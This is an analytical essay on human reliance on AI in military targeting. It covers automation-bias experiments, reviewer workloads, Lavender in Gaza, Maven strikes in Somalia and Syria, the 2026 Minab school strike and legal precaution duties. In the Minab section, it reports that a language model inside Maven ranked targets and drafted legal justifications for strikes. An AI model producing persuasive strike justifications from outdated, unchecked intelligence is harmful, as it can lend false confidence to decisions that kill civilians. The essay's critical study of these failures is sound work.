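| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | about 8% | about 18% |
| Kept own answer when advice was correct | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with correct advice (estimate) | about 89% | about 90% |

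The estimates assume that exactly half of the advice was wrong. They agree well with a separate analysis in the paper, which covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. That analysis gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets still do much better, but their result is based on only 20 mistakes, and the margin of error runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

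The figure for aversion has a worse problem. Most of the roughly 90% who did not switch after correct advice probably agreed with it already. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as hostile, and then learned that the algorithm had too, had no reason to change his answer, yet he appears to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that not switching may reflect confidence in one's first answer as well as distrust of the system. The 45% is therefore very weak evidence of aversion.

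Practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did as well in the easier timed rounds, about 59 of their 258 rounds with correct advice began with a wrong answer, and they switched in about 29 of those, or half. Civilians were right in 52% of practice rounds, so on the same assumption they would have given about 382 wrong first answers and switched in 78 of those cases, or one in five. On this estimate the cadets were also much better at accepting correct advice, whereas the published figures show no difference. But hidden features and a time limit probably lowered both groups' scores below their practice levels, so the estimate only shows roughly how much the choice of denominator matters.

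The civilians' practice score also weakens the comparison. With two possible answers, a person who guesses is right half the time, so many of the civilians may have been guessing. Someone who doesn't know the answer is sensible to take advice, particularly from an adviser who has supposedly had extensive training. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the adjustment cannot remove the other differences between them. The cadets were all at an American military academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men.

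The three years between the surveys also matter, because the experiment measures how people respond to something called an AI algorithm, and public experience of AI changed a great deal between 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap is harmless because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. They are right about the identification task, but their argument doesn't address how people respond to AI. A new group of American students, surveyed at the same time as the cadets, would have been a fairer comparison.

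The paper also gives two conflicting sets of overall switching rates. In the text, cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time and civilians 11.6%, but in the summary tables the rates are 14% and 23%. Cadets probably did switch less often than civilians, since both sets show this, but neither set is reliable enough to use. Cadets switched at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an AI or a human. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, while civilians switched at similar rates for both.

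Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Cadets did respond to the kind of information that ought to matter, but in this experiment it was worthless because both kinds of adviser were right half the time. A contractor's assurance that a detector was extensively tested could similarly mislead an officer fighting in snow if the tests took place in a desert.

### A little knowledge of AI

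Horowitz and Kahn ran the original survey for a different purpose, to learn whether people who understand AI rely on it more or less. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who know a little to trust it too much, and those who know a lot to be more balanced. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

The researchers scored participants on their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI, then looked at how often each changed an answer after AI advice. The predicted probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% around the peak of the curve and 16% for those with the highest scores. The curve has the expected shape, but few people were at the high end, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Because the advice could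 be right or wrong, changing an answer shows reliance on AI, but this is automation bias only when the reliance is excessive.

Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Someone who can recognise the aircraft unaided can check the machine's answer against their own.

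The survey showed no general preference for humans or machines. The public followed a human most readily when the adviser was said to have been extensively tested, but followed the AI more when it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

### When people ignore the machine

In the aircraft task, the advice arrived as a separate message, but detection software usually puts its labels on the picture. Dobos and colleagues tested labels of this kind in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees acted as gunners, using a screen and a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team 500 metres away. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively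 identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels that imitated a real detection program's output, and these were correct in some clips and wrong in others.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong, but the object the stranger was carrying made a large difference. In one series the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and participants decided correctly much less often when it was a camera. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logistic regression, its coefficients for the sharper footage imply correct decisions in about 93% of rifle clips and 29% of camera clips. The trainees often shot people who were holding cameras, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce these errors.

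The briefing may partly explain this result. It warned participants that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some of them to ignore the labels. They also suggest that people favour what they can see for themselves. The sample is small, and the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a shift of several percentage points, so the experiment cannot show that labels have no effect.

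The trainees could also see the stranger. An officer whose screen shows a symbol for a launcher 40 kilometres away cannot see the launcher and may depend on the label much more. This could explain why evidence from people who can see a picture shows so little blind trust, while much of the worry concerns headquarters where staff are several steps removed from the picture. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with and without the picture.

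### The launcher that nobody flagged

People make an error of commission when they follow a system's bad advice. For example, an officer might strike a timber lorry because the software labels it "launcher" on the video. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a detector might score a launcher hidden under good netting below the threshold, so an analyst who opens only flagged images never sees it.

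The aircraft experiment covers only the first kind. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omissions because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Asking soldiers to approve or reject a strike doesn't measure omissions either, since somebody has already proposed the target. To measure them, researchers would have to let people search images in which the software had left some targets unmarked, then compare their results with those of people who searched without software.

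The same problem can affect choices as well as objects. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an invented scene in which aircraft have minutes of fuel left and AI highlights a single building on the commander's screen. The workflow has determined which options he sees before he weighs them. He may examine that building carefully and still miss a better option that the workflow left out.

High accuracy can make both errors more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking comes to feel like a waste of time when it rarely turns up a mistake. If one flag in five is wrong, an analyst who checks 50 a day finds about ten mistakes, so he keeps looking. If one in 200 is wrong, he finds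 a mistake only about every four days.

Analysts can reasonably relax somewhat when a detector is more accurate, and the overall result need not be worse. Suppose a poor detector gets 200 of 1,000 flags wrong and an alert analyst catches 80% of the mistakes, missing 40. If a much better detector gets ten of 1,000 wrong, a relaxed analyst who catches only 20% of the mistakes misses eight.

Relaxed checking becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the army moves from desert to jungle and the good detector starts getting 300 flags wrong, the relaxed analyst accepts 240 of them, instead of the 60 he would have accepted with his old habits. Maven's detectors have lost accuracy in new terrain, and the people using them may have had months of good results before that.

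Checking can also lead analysts to reject correct flags. Suppose 90 of 100 flags are correct. An analyst who rejects half of the ten wrong flags and a fifth of the correct ones removes five mistakes but also 18 real launchers. Lushenko cites studies in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. A human approval step therefore adds safety only if the person can tell good flags from bad ones, and how much it adds depends on which mistake is worse. Missing 18 launchers may be acceptable if acting on a wrong flag would kill a family.

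### An airliner in 1988 and two jets in 2003

Two disasters often serve as examples of opposite errors. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and trusted their own wrong judgement.

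The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower version. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a code that civilian planes use, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The inquiry attributed this partly to stress and to people unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. It also recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew misread good data rather than judging it untrustworthy, and they might have read it correctly on a better display.

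During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn blame a combination of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because established practice favoured the automated settings.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because its descent fitted very broad criteria in the software. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system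 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Automation bias therefore only partly describes what went wrong with the Patriots. The crew relied on the machine more than its accuracy warranted, but the army had taught them to. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about procedures. If an army orders its people to trust a system too much, the fault lies with the senior officers who gave the order, and testing individual operators for bias won't reveal it.

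No general instruction about trusting machines would have prevented both disasters, because more suspicion might have saved the Tornado and more attention to the machine's data might have saved the airliner. Both crews needed help judging, in the little time they had, whether a particular aircraft was behaving like an attacker.

### Explanations and training

Explanations could help with questions of that sort, and the Israeli study is the best evidence that they change what soldiers do. "Explanation" can mean either the evidence for a conclusion, such as the image, its date, a radio intercept and a second sighting, or an account of how the model worked, such as a heat map showing which pixels raised the score.

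A heat map is useful to an engineer. If the bright area covers the trees' shadow instead of the vehicle, the model has probably learned the wrong thing, and the engineer can find better training images. The officer cannot retrain the model before half past six. He might decide to ignore this flag if he knows how to read the map, but a bright patch over the vehicle would not tell him whether it is a launcher or a timber lorry. A convincing heat map may even reassure him without good reason. The original frame, a second source and the detector's record in similar woodland would help him more.

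In the research that Kahn and colleagues summarise, the designs that work best against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand too much thought can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This is consistent with the Israeli result, because a soldier who sees the underlying intelligence has something to verify. But a higher approval rate after an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation worked, since it could also reflect misplaced trust.

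The case for training rests largely on the West Point cadets, who are all taught about working with AI. They followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that education may explain the result but say that their design cannot prove it.

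Their own figures give some reason for doubt. Once the analysis separated cadets from civilians, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor practice scores had a significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice. Something about the cadets made a difference, perhaps military training in general, the kind of person who gets into West Point, or how seriously they took the task. Participation was voluntary, and 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, earning a few bonus points in one of their courses. A trial that gave AI training to a randomly chosen half of the cadets would test the effect of that training better than another comparison with civilians.

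The content of the training also matters. The Australian trainees were warned that the labels might be wrong, and correct labels then did not measurably help them. If the warning was the cause, telling soldiers to be sceptical may only replace one error with another. Instructors could instead run exercises in the terrain where a unit will fight, with a mix of correct and incorrect output from the detector it will use, and tell soldiers after each decision whether they were right. Soldiers would learn, for example, that the detector is good at identifying tanks on roads and poor at identifying anything under netting. They would need to update this knowledge whenever engineers changed the model.

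Practice without the machine may be just as important. Dobos and colleagues describe the worry that people who hand over hard decisions gradually lose the ability to make them, which philosophers call moral deskilling. The argument is theoretical, and an experiment of 12 short clips cannot test it. But analysts could lose the ability to recognise a launcher in a picture in the same way. An analyst who has spent two years confirming the software's boxes may be no better than the civilians at the aircraft task, and would then have little choice but to accept the software's output.

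## Speed and volume in war: Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Even an analyst who can interpret an image without software needs time to examine it. In a war, headquarters decides how many candidate targets each reviewer receives and what the reviewer must do when the software gives one a high score. Those decisions can make approval a formality even if nobody involved trusts the software much.

The average time available for each candidate is a matter of division:

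time per candidate = (number of reviewers × hours each works) / number of candidates

Suppose ten analysts work eight-hour shifts and receive 80 candidates a day, which allows an hour for each. A new detector raises the number to 800, leaving six minutes for each. If headquarters then moves half the analysts to other work because the software is so productive, that falls to three minutes, which is enough time to read the database entry but not to find the original image, request a newer one and telephone someone who knows the district, as an analyst could in an hour.

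The number of mistakes that get through can grow faster than the number of candidates if analysts have less time to check each one. Suppose one candidate in 20 is wrong, and analysts catch 80% of the wrong ones when they have an hour for each candidate but only 30% when they have three minutes. Of the original 80 candidates, checked for an hour each, four are wrong and on average fewer than one gets through. Of the 800, checked for three minutes each, 40 are wrong and on average 28 get through. The detector's accuracy and the analysts' skill are the same in both cases.

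A procedure can remove judgement even when there is plenty of time. If staff must accept every candidate that scores above 90, an officer who approves a 91 is following instructions, and whoever set the threshold made the real decision. Paperwork can have a similar effect. An officer who must justify rejections in writing, but not approvals, will probably approve more doubtful cases at the end of a shift.

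Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all rely on the same record. An intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander may each confirm that a plan matches a database entry labelled "naval headquarters" without checking the entry against a recent image. Each may also check less carefully because they know two others will review the plan.

### From 2,000 people to 20

The best-known staffing figure comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the output of the most efficient American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people. The older cell had more than 2,000. The figure compares exercises with a war two decades earlier and does not describe a staff cut, although other writers often present it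 as one. It also measures only output, so it does not show whether the smaller team approved more wrong targets. The Corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people, working without a break, 72 seconds per decision.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a bigger claim about Iran in March 2026, in an interview that Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* rebroadcast. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in 2003 had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to less than two and a half minutes.

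Sankar sells the software, and no public record supports his numbers. He was probably describing how staff assemble known targets into a plan, since one person could not have gathered intelligence on 2,000 sites in two weeks. Even so, planners who spend minutes on a site instead of days have far fewer chances to notice something odd about it.

Software that saves time does not have to have this effect. If 49 other planners had spent the same two weeks only verifying targets, they would have checked each of the 2,000 targets for almost two more hours. Commanders choose whether to use the saved time to check targets, produce more of them or reduce staff.

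### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most detailed public account of people reviewing machine-generated targets very quickly comes from Gaza. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), his investigation in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They told him that the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting units.

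It takes about 206 hours to do 37,000 reviews at 20 seconds each, and about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty analysts working ten-hour days could finish the short reviews in roughly a day and the longer ones in a month. Ten minutes is an illustrative figure, not a standard from any army's rules, but Israel seems to have had enough people and time for longer reviews. It had called up some 300,000 reservists, and the war lasted far longer than a month.

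The officer told Abraham that he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 reviews would take only 20 minutes, so a shortage of time can't fully explain his speed unless other duties filled the rest of his shift. He seems to have been doing what the procedure required.

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender's output after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed would not have been militants. Checking that a target was male would have removed only the women among them, so most of the wrong names would have passed. The sample is also weak evidence of accuracy after any later change to the threshold.

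The officers said that the length of the list changed with the rating commanders would accept, and that the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communications resembled those of fighters. A phone that had changed hands could cause the same error. A stricter threshold would probably have excluded some of these people, so on this account the errors came as much from the threshold commanders accepted as from the model.

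In response to Abraham's investigation, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its orders require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the person meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own, stricter rules. The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that cross-checks sources can serve as a target list, whatever its official purpose, if staff treat a high rating as sufficient. An order to examine each target also does not require analysts to spend a minimum time on it unless the order specifies one. Logs showing how long analysts kept each file open and how many names they rejected could settle the dispute, but Israel has not published any.

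Later reporting put more of the blame on the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may attack. In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (December 2024), the New York Times reported that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, against a much wider range of targets than before. It also found that officers often estimated how many civilians were present from mobile phone use across a neighbourhood, without watching the building itself. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had followed the law.

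A longer review might save a man whom Lavender misidentified as a fighter, but it would not save the family living above a correctly identified fighter if the rules allowed the officer to accept their deaths. Critics who attribute most of Gaza's civilian deaths to Lavender therefore need evidence of how often it was wrong, and nobody has published records linking individual strikes to its ratings. The military has confirmed that the database exists and that the rules changed. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the shifting threshold still rest on testimony from officers Abraham did not name.

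### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

For Somalia, unlike Gaza, there are figures from before and after an army introduced AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, compares American strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. Katrina Manson found that Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in that month. Airwars collects reports of each alleged strike and records the lowest credible number of civilian deaths. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version of the investigation published in The Intercept. The last row is calculated from those figures.

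| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, while strikes increased by a factor of about 2.4. If the average strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths, or nearly two thirds, therefore resulted from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 from a higher average toll per strike.

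That does not rule out a role for Maven, whose purpose was to find more targets faster. But the increase in strikes began before Maven arrived. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), US Africa Command (AFRICOM) counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in the first months of 2019. Amnesty International said at the time that strikes had tripled since 2016. If it was comparing 2018 with 2016, there were about 16 strikes in 2016, and the number more than doubled in 2017, although Maven arrived only in the last weeks of that year. Strikes rose by only a third in 2018, Maven's first full year.

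Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll per strike. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The new rules covered all of the later period but only part of the earlier one, so one would expect civilian harm to rise even without Maven.

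Some wider evidence supports this explanation. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 air operations since 2007. The review linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. It also used Airwars data, so the two investigations are not independent. It does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the intensity of fighting, which can change at the same time.

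The rise in the share of harmful strikes may also be due to chance. About nine of the 64 strikes before December 2017 (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 afterwards (one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. The harmful strikes did not become deadlier either. On these estimates, they killed an average of about 2.8 civilians each before December 2017 and 2.5 afterwards.

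A single attack near the line dividing the two periods makes a surprising difference. Defense One (2019) reported that a drone strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017 allegedly killed five civilians. If Airwars counts all five among the 79 deaths in the later period, moving them to the earlier period changes the totals to 30 and 74, and the later total is about 2.5 times the earlier one. If it counts them among the 25 earlier deaths, moving them to the later period changes the totals to 20 and 84, and the later total is more than four times the earlier one.

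It is also unclear how many of the later strikes involved Maven. Special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the software because it was wrong so often, so some of the 153 strikes may have had no AI input. Shabibi says the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified, and the Pentagon rarely discloses when it uses AI in a strike. Without that information, nobody can compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not.

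Shabibi acknowledges most of these limits. He concludes in the subtitle of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, though they would not show a real improvement if looser rules had outweighed it. Readers could take the headline to mean that AI caused the deaths, but the comparison cannot support that stronger claim.

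Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures. The published article contains no Pentagon response. AFRICOM has long rejected most claims of civilian harm in Somalia, arguing in 2019 that the armed group al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced residents into making false claims. Some of the reports may be false, but false reports could explain the increase only if they became more common after December 2017. AFRICOM's own numbers are not a reliable check either. The Intercept (2020) found that AFRICOM's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, yet AFRICOM acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

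### A vehicle near Barisha

Unlike the Somali totals, a 2019 case from Syria links a Maven detection to identifiable people. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat's two friends died, and he lost an arm.

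In Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had not found. The harm came when someone then concluded that its occupants were a threat. An earlier warning gives a commander more time to send a second sensor, but during a raid he may use it to attack sooner. Manson's book is the source for Maven's role, and Barakat gave his account to the American broadcaster NPR. The military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review, so it is still unknown what evidence the commander had about the men in the vehicle.

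### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States said it struck more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Democracy Now! reported that the total had reached 11,000 by the war's 32nd day, which works out to about 320 a day after the first day, or one every four and a half minutes.

The 86 seconds measures how fast targets were attacked, not how long each was reviewed. Many of the first day's targets were deliberate, meaning that staff had studied them in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check the targets again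 in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Centcom has not published the number of review teams, but a hypothetical 20 teams sharing 1,000 targets and working for 48 hours without a break could spend just under an hour on each.

Entries on an old list may be out of date, and a final review catches this only if the reviewer checks newer information. The list's age also overstates how much time staff had to work on it. Officials told Bloomberg that the White House's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. A country that chooses when to start a war can usually take another day to check its targets. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, objected to the haste in remarks reproduced in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was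 Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. She contrasted it with the pressure on troops who are responding to an attack and have no time to plan.

### The school in Minab

One of the sites on the first day's list was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, a two-storey building in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds while classes were in session.

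Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites journalists at Drop Site News for at least 156 deaths, with the same numbers of children and teachers, so this may be the prosecutor's count. Military Times had reported at least 168 deaths in March, citing UN and Iranian officials.

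The mistake began years earlier. The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and American records still classified the site as a Guard facility. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall that separated the building from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts, and it appeared in Iranian business listings.

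At least one American analyst detected changes to the site as early as 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's investigation. The analyst logged the changes in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting, so the correction did not reach the people choosing targets.

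The New York Times reported in June, according to NDTV, that targeting officials were also using satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. Seven years before the strike was 2019, yet a commercial image from 2018 already showed the pitch and the painted walls. The military's image may have been older or less clear than the reports suggest, or perhaps it showed these features and nobody recognised them as signs of a school.

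Centcom then created coordinates from outdated material from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to CNN's account of the preliminary findings. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review it. Their review was routine but not compulsory, and the Pentagon had cut Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one and kept them out of the planning. Officials do not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

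A five-minute internet search on each target might have helped. For 1,000 targets, that takes about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people. Security officers may object that a burst of searches about Iranian sites could reveal a plan, but staff can spread the searches over the years a site is on the list.

### Human error, software error or both

In March, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. His sources said that analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argued that AI would probably not have made the same error, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but took a similar view. He told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly flown to the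 coordinates someone gave them.

This explains well how the wrong classification arose. Nobody has produced evidence that a detector mistook a playground for a parade ground, or that software chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point about the published reporting. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that people kept the final decision over what to attack and when.

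But it explains less well why nobody caught the error before the missiles were launched. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These personnel had expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. If that is accurate, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as reassurance, although the system may never have checked for the problem.

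Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The software may therefore have worked as its contract required while the headquarters relied on a check that did not exist. A person familiar with the work said that, after the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some anomalies. This partly supports Albergotti's belief that software could have helped. It also suggests that Maven lacked such a check in February, or had a weaker one, though the company has not said so.

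The human review had a similar gap. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would have sent the site to have its satellite images compared by computer vision. But reviewers with an old picture and an old label had little reason to notice one, so the comparison that might have exposed the mistake would happen only if someone already suspected it. Headquarters could avoid this by running the comparison on every target whose record is older than a set limit.

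"Over-reliance on AI" is a vague finding, because the officials did not tell Bloomberg which function people had relied on. It could mean that staff trusted a map symbol without opening the record behind it, or that they accepted Maven's ranking of the school as a first-day target. Military Times reports that the language model Claude, inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If it drafted one for Minab from the old classification, the lawyer may have read a coherent argument about a naval facility, though no public evidence shows that this happened.

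It is also unknown who moved the site onto the first day's list, whether anyone opened a recent image in the last 48 hours, and why the analyst's 2019 note never reached the main database. What needs repair depends on the answers. A better connection between databases would have helped if everyone downstream was reading carefully, but if people had stopped reading, the note might still have gone unseen.

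### The state of the investigation

Centcom's preliminary review had found by early March that the United States was probably responsible for the strike. Cooper ordered a full investigation that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related review of the intelligence had been delayed. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. They described a series of smaller failures and missed opportunities rather than a single catastrophic decision.

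The government has confirmed little of this. It has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

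In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon personnel that they intended to withhold the American report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. They had made no final decision on timing, and a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. Until it does, the account of what happened inside Centcom depends on anonymous officials who said they could share only part of what they knew.

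## Who is responsible when the observation was wrong

Even a full report on Minab might not settle who should be held responsible for the strike, because the law sets different tests for analysts, commanders, superiors, software developers and states. An invented case is easier to work through.

During a war, software merges phone signals, vehicle movements and satellite images of a town, and labels a clinic "brigade headquarters" with 88% confidence. The vehicles are ambulances, the aerials on the roof belong to a dispatch radio, and the calls at three in the morning come from doctors on night duty. An analyst reads the entry for four minutes and agrees with it. A colonel approves a strike for the next day, and it kills 14 patients and staff. Her superior, a general, had told her headquarters to approve 60 targets a day. The engineer who trained the model had used examples of headquarters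 in open country. None of the four knew that the building was a clinic, although its address was on a public list of medical sites that nobody checked.

### The duty to check

The duty of precaution required the colonel to make every feasible check that the building was military, given the circumstances at the time and both military and humanitarian needs. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available before the strike. Neither the deaths nor the colonel's sincerity is therefore enough to show whether she broke the law.

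Checking the list would have taken two minutes, and she had until the next day. If rockets had been hitting her troops from the building, less checking would have been feasible. The general's quota is a poor excuse, since an army could otherwise reduce its legal duties by ordering its staff to hurry. The check also mattered more than most because clinics have special protection. Even if soldiers fight from a clinic, the attacker must normally give a warning, with time to comply, before striking it.

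The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes respect for international humanitarian law. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* accepts that commanders may use software to inform targeting decisions, but says that a commander who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy that law.

A second check helps only if it tests the step that went wrong. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In the clinic case, the legal qualification was right, because a brigade headquarters is a lawful target, and so was the location. The classification was wrong, because the software treated aerials and night-time calls as signs of a headquarters. A new satellite image showing the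 building where the database put it would have confirmed the location without exposing the mistake.

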